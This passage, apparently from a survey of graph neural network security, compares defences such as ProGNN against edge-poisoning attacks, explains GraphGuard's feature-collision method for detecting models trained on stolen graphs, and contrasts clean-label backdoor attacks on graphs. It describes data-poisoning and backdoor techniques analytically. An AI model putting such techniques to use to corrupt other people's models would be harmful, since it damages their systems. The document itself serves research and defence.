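Several defences try to repair the graph or limit the influence of suspicious edges. One of the best known, ProGNN, learns a cleaned version of the graph while it trains the classifier. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Cora, its accuracy was 83.8% on the clean graph and 83.0% after Metattack. ProGNN also withstood Metacon. Peng and Xu found that MetaDist reduced its accuracy more, from 85.0% to 78.7% on Cora and from 95.6% to 85.6% on PolBlogs.

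None of these attacks took ProGNN into account when choosing edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested the harder case, in which the attacker designs the attack knowing the defence and its parameters. Yoon and colleagues cite it as showing that such attacks can severely damage supposedly robust networks. A defence that stops a ready-made Metattack may therefore work only against that particular set of edges.

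Certificates avoid this problem, but only for small budgets. Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method described earlier, needs a lead of more than 56 votes to withstand 28 false labels, which requires at least 57 classifiers. If 28 labels are 10% of the total, there are about 280 labels to divide among the classifiers. Each would get about five, fewer than the seven subjects it has to tell apart.

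False edges are even harder to defend against. If the classifiers all use the same graph, one false edge could affect all of them, so the defender has to divide up the graph as well as the labels. But a GNN given only a fraction of the edges loses much of the information it was built to use.

### A collision that detects stolen data

*GraphGuard* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the collision objective on graphs to protect data. It describes a company that owns a valuable graph, such as a map of which proteins interact, and suspects that someone has trained a GNN on it without permission and now sells access to the model. The company can query the model but does not want to reveal the graph's edges, which were expensive to discover.

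GraphGuard has the owner alter the node features before others get the data. Later, the owner sends the suspect model the same nodes without any edges and averages the probabilities it gives to their correct labels. A high average suggests that the model was trained on those nodes. For this to work, the average must be high for models trained on the graph and low for other models.

To produce that difference, the owner chooses the features X that minimise

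‖φ(A, X) − φ(I, X)‖ − L(f(I, X), Y).

Here φ(A, X) contains the nodes' representations computed with their edges, and φ(I, X) contains their representations computed without them, since the identity matrix I links each node only to itself. The classifier f and its feature extractor φ belong to a surrogate model that the owner has trained or downloaded. Y contains the correct labels.

The first term is a feature collision, which Wu and colleagues take explicitly from Poison Frogs. It brings each node close to an isolated copy of itself, so that whatever a thief's model learns about the node in the graph also applies to the copy. The second term makes the surrogate misclassify the isolated copies. A model that hasn't trained on the copies should then misclassify them too, while a model that trains on them has to adjust its weights more to fit their labels.

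The algorithm changes only the features. In each round, it computes the gradient for every feature and selects the k features whose gradients are largest in absolute value. It sets a selected feature to 0 if its gradient is positive and to 1 if it is negative. The features therefore stay binary and need no rounding at the end.

Being limited to whole flips matters less here than in a collision between two different nodes. Suppose a word occurs in one paper but in neither of its two neighbours, and the network averages each paper with its neighbours once. The paper's value for this word is 1/3 with its edges and 1 without them, a gap of 2/3. Removing the word from the paper makes both values 0, and adding it to both neighbours makes both values 1. Both changes give an exact match because the average of identical values is that same value. The same flips also affect the neighbours' own gaps,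 so matching every node at once is harder, but it still doesn't require fractional changes.

Both sides of the collision move whenever X changes, which evidently does not stop the method from working. Wu and colleagues tested it in the inductive setting with four types of GNN that trained on the altered data. They counted how many training nodes the owner could identify while wrongly accusing only 1% of the others, and compared GraphGuard with an earlier method that had the advantage of querying with the edges:

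| Dataset | GCN, earlier method | GCN, GraphGuard | GIN, earlier method | GIN, GraphGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.7% | 94.5% | 17.4% | 74.0% |
| Citeseer | 83.2% | 100% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 61.8% | 100% | 40.7% | 100% |
| Flickr | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

GIN is a network that sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them. Detection also still worked after an attempt to clean the stolen graph by editing its edges, because the marks are in the features.

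These results do not show that the collision survived training. Wu and colleagues report no test of either term alone, and the second might account for much of the effect. If the altered features contradict a node's label, an innocent model will rarely predict that label, while a model that has memorised the node will. To justify the first term, Wu and colleagues show that the difference between two outputs is at most a constant times the difference between the representations, then treat reducing the difference in representations as equivalent to reducing the difference in outputs. But the bound guarantees similar outputs only when the representations are close enough, and only for the network in which the owner measured them.

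GraphGuard also has an easier task than Poison Frogs. It brings together two versions of the same node, which share a label, and succeeds if the model becomes more confident in that label. The owner can also spread the changes over many nodes and average the results. A poisoner has to bring together nodes from different classes, then rely on training to move one target across a decision boundary.

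GraphGuard's objective also has no term like β‖x − b‖², which keeps a poisoned image close to its base. The number of rounds and the value of k limit the changes, but its second term favours features that point to another class. If the nodes are papers, their altered words might lead a careful labeller to disagree with the labels, though this may not matter to an owner marking their own data.

### What clean-label backdoors bring together

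The best-known clean-label backdoors on graphs don't use feature collisions, although they sound closer to Poison Frogs than GraphGuard does. Xu and Picek alter molecules without matching them to anything in feature space. Zhang, Ma and Dai optimise their trigger nodes to dominate a prediction, not to make one node resemble another.

The attacks on pre-trained graph models by Luo et al. and Lin et al. match representations, but they move the representation of the input that the attacker wants misclassified, whereas Poison Frogs leaves that representation in place.

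Saha and colleagues needed collisions for their image backdoor because they kept the patch out of the training data. Xu and Picek put the trigger into the training molecules, so the network can learn to associate it with the label directly, and the attack doesn't need a collision.
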